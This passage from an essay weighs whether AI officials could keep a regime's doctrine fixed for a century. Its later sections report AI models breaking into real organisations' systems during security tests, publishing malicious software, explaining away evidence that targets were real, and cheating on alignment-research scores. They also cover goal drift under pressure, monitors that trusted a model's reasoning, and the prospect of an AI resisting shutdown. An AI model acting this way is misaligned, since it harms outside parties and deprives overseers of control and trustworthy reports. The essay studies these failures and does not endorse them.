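A regime doesn't need to dominate its rivals if they can't hurt it. North Korea's nuclear weapons and the artillery it has aimed at Seoul already make invading it extremely dangerous. MacAskill thinks that future technology could make defence much easier than attack everywhere, especially between star systems. Whoever settled a star system first could then keep it indefinitely. Karnofsky adds that the great powers might agree to divide up space and never attack each other's share.

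Strong defence would remove the danger of conquest and much of the pressure to reform. A secure regime could stay poor, ban new techniques and keep its old AI. People could still see foreign wealth, but with obedient AI officials this would matter only if it changed the minds of those who controlled the AI. Together, strong defence and AI loyal to a fixed text would resolve most of Caplan's dilemma without a world government.

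A regime cannot easily know that its defence will hold. Constantinople's land walls protected it for about a thousand years, until Ottoman cannon broke through them in 1453. MacAskill accepts that strong defence has always been temporary, but thinks it could become permanent if it still held once there was nothing left to invent. Until then, a regime has to watch its rivals' research and be ready to respond, so it still faces some of the pressure to upgrade.

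### Would a world government rot?

Hanson raises a different problem in *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias. A world government would have no competitors, and he thinks many systems without competition slowly decay. For example, programmers keep changing software to suit new needs until its parts depend on one another so much that further changes become very expensive and someone replaces it. Laws become more tangled over time, old firms grow more slowly than young ones, industries with only a few firms innovate less, and empires rise and fall. Hanson ends with questions rather than a prediction. One is whether keeping a world government simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay.

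His examples show that old systems often become less flexible, but not that this is what ends them. He himself notes that a firm's chance of dying doesn't seem to depend on its age, and most studies of empires find much the same after the first two centuries. Old software and old firms also tend to disappear when somebody offers something better. A world government could prevent anyone from offering an alternative, so it could become very inefficient and still stay in power.

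A government without rivals might eventually become too incompetent to cope with emergencies. A speaker in *A Brief Chat on World Government* argues that organisations without rivals decline until two crises at once can destroy them. Suppose that serious crises occur independently, once every twenty years on average. A government that collapses whenever two or more happen in the same year would last an average of about 830 years. One that can handle three in a year, but not four, would last about four million. Real crises often cause one another, so both figures are too high, but a fairly small loss of competence could still greatly shorten a government's life.

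Those who think lock-in is feasible can reply that AI institutions would decay less than human ones. AI copies that are reset don't become complacent, and an institution could keep backups of everything it needs to rebuild. It could also rehearse crises against AI opponents, which would replace some of the pressure that rivals provide. Much of the decay Hanson describes comes from adapting old systems to new circumstances, and a society that stopped changing altogether would not need to do that. AI could also simplify the laws, as Emperor Justinian's lawyers did for Rome, though it would have to decide what the old laws had meant.

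Hanson has since come to worry about a world government that doesn't decay. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he considers futarchy, a system he invented in which betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. He fears that a world government run this way, with the goals of preserving itself and pleasing its residents, could prevent rivals from arising while its culture gradually declined towards extinction. He was writing about betting markets, but a competent AI administration would raise the same concern.

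A world government could try to stay competent by letting its provinces compete, as rival states do now. In Overcoming Bias' *Dangers of Competent Governance*, Hanson suggests that weak government may have been a big reason for past competition and the cultural change it produced. Competing provinces would probably develop different values too. AI loyal to a fixed text could let them compete over methods while enforcing the same doctrine in all of them, but it would have to ban any methods the doctrine forbade, even if they were the most successful.

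## Whether AI systems obey and keep their values

The AI officials imagined so far obey their controllers and keep the same aims for a century. Nobody has built such a system, but researchers have begun to measure how closely AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own) follow instructions and keep to a goal. There is also some early evidence on whether values survive when one model replaces another.

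### Staying within an order

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that four of its Claude models had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations while taking security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the real internet. Anthropic at first considered the break-ins close to an operational failure, because the models kept writing that their targets were simulated. After a longer investigation, it decided that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs.

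In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model then entered a security company's database. Anthropic re-ran the model from several points in the record after changing the evidence it was given. Stronger hints that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning because the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

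Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier hours of work were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. This is encouraging for a regime that plans to use reset copies as judges, because a copy with no stake in the task seems less inclined to explain away inconvenient facts.

Another model, which Anthropic used only internally, stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but in most re-runs it carried on. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made it much less likely to continue.

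None of these models rebelled. Anthropic found that they kept working on the task it had set, had no further goals and didn't hide what they had done. They exceeded their authority but broke no explicit order about targets, because nobody had told them which systems were off limits. They behaved like an official so eager to meet a quota that he ignores every sign he should stop. Such an official doesn't want the ruler's job, but he can still do the ruler serious harm. AI police ordered to trace a leaflet might break into a neighbouring country's ministries and cause a war.

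Each of these incidents involved a single model working alone, but an AI administration would consist of many systems working together. A study summarised on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This matters for any regime that expects its AI officials to inspect one another.

It is unclear whether newer models stay within their authority more reliably. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did this only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about how far these results apply to the real world.

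Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning that Mythos 5 would behave so badly. None of them included an exercise that showed signs of being both simulated and real and had no permitted solution. Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the incident. Its new live monitors reliably stopped this kind of behaviour, but an AI monitor that judged the model partly by its written reasoning would have missed it, because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

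### Long tasks and mixed messages

An official who obeys at first may gradually lose sight of his task. To study this in AI, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. Each model had a goal, such as keeping the carbon emissions of the fund's companies low, and then received news and emails that favoured a rival goal, such as profit. The researchers scored drift from 0 to 1 by comparing each model's investments with and without this pressure. A model that put 80% of its budget into companies that suited its goal without pressure, and 60% with it, would score 0.2.

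When the instructions only stated the goal, models told to maximise profit drifted by 0.51 to 0.93, and models told to minimise emissions drifted by 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the models more emphatically to ignore everything except the goal prevented most of this drift. It returned when the researchers told the models to pursue profit for a while so that they could cut emissions later. GPT-4o mini had trouble switching back after only 16 rounds of trading, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly even after 64. All the models were worse at selling the old investments than at choosing new ones.

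Human regimes also find it hard to end temporary measures. The Bolsheviks founded their secret police in 1917 as an "extraordinary commission", and its successors lasted as long as the Soviet Union.

Arike and colleagues suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions, though they call their evidence for this only suggestive. Putting a long stretch of meaningless text between the instructions and the decisions caused much less drift, so forgetting was probably not the main cause.

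Newer models do much better on the basic test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure in any model tested except GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal, several continued in the wrong direction, although the original goal was still in their instructions. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. In a second simulation, where the models decided the order of a hospital queue, most returned to the original goal.

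A newly appointed AI official may therefore learn bad habits from its predecessor's files, even if it starts with the right values. Resetting the official would not help much if it then had to read the same files, so the regime would have to check its records as carefully as it checks its staff.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether models switch goals when their instructions really do change. After 15 rounds, they replaced the profit goal in the instructions with the emissions goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. A version of Sonnet that reasoned at length before acting did much better. If a state's AI is meant to be loyal to an office, a similar failure would leave some officials carrying out a dead ruler's policy after his successor had reversed it.

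Models also have values of their own from training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents 12 tasks and a rule that put one value above another, such as speed above security. The agents then encountered comments in the program favouring the other value. Under this pressure, GPT-5 mini broke the rule favouring speed increasingly often, and in every run by the ninth task, but it rarely broke a rule favouring security. Models differ in which values they give up, though. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes gave up privacy when the comments favoured more useful data.

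A regime that bought a foreign model and only wrote its doctrine into the instructions would therefore be taking a risk, because dissidents might win over its AI officials by appealing to values the developer had trained into them. Training the doctrine into the model would probably work better, though the regime would have to trust the training.

AI officials that work for months can't keep a complete record of their work in view, so they have to compress it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, identifies this compression as a cause of goal drift because it can silently erase information. It also describes a mathematical argument that agents with different roles can end up acting almost identically when their instructions are weak compared with their general training. An AI inspector might then make the same choices as the AI minister it was supposed to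 inspect.

### Every new model is a successor

Copying a model preserves its values exactly, but replacing it with a better one does not. The developer has to train a new network, or train an old one much further, and then teach it how to behave. The old model can help by writing examples or grading answers, and the developer can reuse the same written principles, much as a ruler can give his heir the tutors and books he had. But neither the developer nor the ruler can transfer values directly. Developers can test a new model more thoroughly than Franco could test Juan Carlos, but they can't observe everything it would do once it had power.

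Commercial models change considerably between releases. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive open models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one release to the next, compared with about 2 expected from a simple estimate of random variation. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the measured values of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families became more concentrated over successive generations. It also found that the training that turns a raw model into an assistant moved different models' values in different directions. So newer models may have more definite values than older ones, but not the same values. Developers weren't trying to keep values fixed, though, and some of the changes were probably deliberate.

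Traits can also pass between models without anyone intending it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to prefer owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained words, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. That copy produced numbers to train the next, and so on for ten generations.

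When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls every time, its immediate successor 55.6% of the time, and the tenth generation 21.1%. The original model, without owl training, never mentioned owls in 300 answers. After the large first drop, the rate fell by about a tenth of its previous value each generation. If that decline continued, the rate would be about 7% after ten more generations.

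The trait could also persist where ordinary questions didn't reveal it. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions the models had been given during training, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed the preference.

A value that a regime wants to keep may therefore fade if each model learns only from the previous one's output. An unwanted disposition, such as a secret loyalty, might also spread through data that look harmless and then go undetected in behavioural tests. Tools that read a model's internal activity might find it, although the researchers here knew what to look for.

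The experiment is weak evidence about how often either would happen. Vo and colleagues chose two of their three lineages because an unusually large share of those lineages' answers passed the filter. They also cite other work in which this kind of transmission disappeared when training adjusted all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on. A regime would also teach its doctrine directly to every generation instead of relying on lists of numbers to transmit it.

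Even a small risk of changed values at each replacement would matter to a regime that had to replace its AI fifty times in a century to keep up with its rivals. If each replacement had an independent 2% chance of permanently changing the AI's values, the original values would have a 36% chance of surviving all fifty. If the risk were 0.1%, their chance of surviving would be 95%. No experiment so far comes close to showing which figure is more realistic.

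### AI that trains its successors

A regime could accept some change in each new model if it could find and correct the change before deploying the model. The best evidence that AI could do this work comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, power seeking and flattery, mainly in small open models. The agents read earlier research, trained a model, received a score and tried again, for up to two days.

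The agents reduced all ten. According to Anthropic's summary, their best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. The models also improved on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 human safety researchers, but the researchers had no chance to test and revise their ideas before submitting them.

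In another experiment, which resembles a succession more closely, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the somewhat more capable Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released version of Opus 4.8.

An optimistic ruler could conclude that each generation of AI will soon be able to train the next one cheaply. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's idea of making each new system only slightly stronger than its testers would suit this plan. A sceptic would reply that the agents could fix only problems that somebody already knows how to measure. Chen and colleagues accept that some failures may be too new or too rare for any test to exist. They also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, which an AI official would need to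 do its job.

The AI trainer also has to be trustworthy. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. The agents mostly resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods that the study reported as its best came from these attempts.

For now, the sceptic seems closer to the truth about doctrines. Researchers broadly agree on what a deceptive answer looks like, but no test could have settled in advance whether a Chinese factory owner counted as a revolutionary, or whether 5% interest was still usury. AI trainers might become very good at removing flattery and still pass on a slightly altered doctrine.

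### Loyalty that nobody can punish

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say in their report for Forethought that people currently know less about controlling advanced AI than about controlling other people, but they expect this to reverse with enough time and effort. An institution can put an AI through many simulated crises, inspect its internal workings and reset it, none of which it can do to a general.

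By contrast, Scott Veitch, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people with threats of punishment and appeals to loyalty, sacrifice and honour. Neither works on an AI agent, since the state can't imprison or frighten it, and it can only simulate devotion to the party. He thinks machine loyalty is therefore not loyalty in any human sense, and that governments won't be able to align autonomous AI reliably.

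Veitch is right that punishment wouldn't deter an AI as it deters a person. But rulers rely on fear and devotion because they can't directly change what their officers want. Developers can directly change an AI's goals, though imperfectly, and a ruler doesn't need an AI's devotion if it reliably carries out orders. Human loyalty is also less secure than Veitch suggests. The Shah's generals declared the army neutral even though they had careers, oaths and families at stake.

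The objection is stronger when training has gone wrong. An officer who has stopped believing in the cause may keep obeying because he fears prison or wants his pension. An AI with the wrong values has no such reason to obey. The ruler can retrain it or shut it down, but a sufficiently capable system might stop him. A government that replaced all its officers with AI would give up a safeguard that, though flawed, doesn't depend on everyone having the right values.

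Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also warn that if people keep building more numerous and more capable AI systems without learning to align them, misaligned AI could end up permanently in power. So if AI is disobedient, human politics won't necessarily return to its old pattern of coups and reforms. The ruler would lose his regime and doctrine, but his subjects might not gain control.

### How far the evidence reaches

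All this evidence covers very short periods. The longest run in Anthropic's incidents lasted about 34 hours, and a century is roughly 26,000 times as long. The systems were also much weaker than the AI that would have to run an entire state.

Some of the failures may disappear as AI improves. Models from 2025 already resisted pressure that had made some 2024 models drift from their goals, and GPT-5.1 also resisted bad habits in the records it inherited. The early experiments on goal drift and a small model's preference for owls are a poor basis for predicting the behavior of far more capable systems.

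The difficulty of testing seems more likely to last. A more capable system would probably be better at telling a test from real use, and could give an inspector more persuasive reasons for what it did. Better inspectors would help, but they would need testing too.

Inspectors may also find it harder to read what new models write while they reason. Developers often make models more capable through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that this training changed the language in which a model reasoned on tasks that were new to it. Models that started out identical but were trained separately also became harder for one another to understand. Within its mathematical framework, the paper proves that this drift has no upper limit and that developers can't restrain it without also restraining the model's expected reward.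 If this holds in practice, training that makes AI officials more capable will also make them harder to supervise by reading their reasoning.

However, these studies measure the reliability of AI that companies developed quickly for many different uses, not to serve as officials that would keep one doctrine for centuries. A dominant state that spent decades on a single model could probably make it much more reliable.

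### Freezing or upgrading

A regime could avoid the risks of replacing its AI by continuing to copy one model whose faults it had discovered over many years of use. Forethought points out that a society that went further and halted all technological progress might not develop the means to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable. A regime with rivals would be in danger much sooner.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each upgrade has a 1% chance of replacing the regime's doctrine, and that each year of its AI's age adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly risk of conquest. If the regime upgrades every *n* years, its AI is on average *n*/2 years old, so the total yearly risk of losing either power or doctrine is about 1/*n* + 0.1*n* per cent.

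| Years between upgrades | Yearly risk to the doctrine | Yearly risk of conquest | Chance of keeping both for a century |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.33% | 0.3% | 53% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 33% |
| 20 | 0.05% | 2% | 13% |

The regime does best by upgrading about every three years, which gives it only a slightly better than even chance of keeping both for a century. If each upgrade were a hundred times safer, the best interval would be about four months, and the total risk would fall only tenfold. This is because the lowest achievable risk in this example is proportional to the square root of the risk per upgrade.

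A regime might compromise by upgrading the AI that designs its weapons and runs its factories while leaving an old, trusted model in command. The old model would then have to give orders to systems that it understood less and less. It could refuse to use anything it didn't understand, but then the regime would again face much of the danger of falling behind.

Rivals could also agree to slow down together. Anthropic supports pacing the development of the most advanced AI in a coordinated and verifiable way, so that safety research has time to keep up. If an agreement halved the risk of conquest from each year of a model's age, the best interval in the example would lengthen to about four and a half years, and the total risk would fall by about 30%. Dictatorships that joined would also benefit, because they would have more time to make sure that each new model kept their values.
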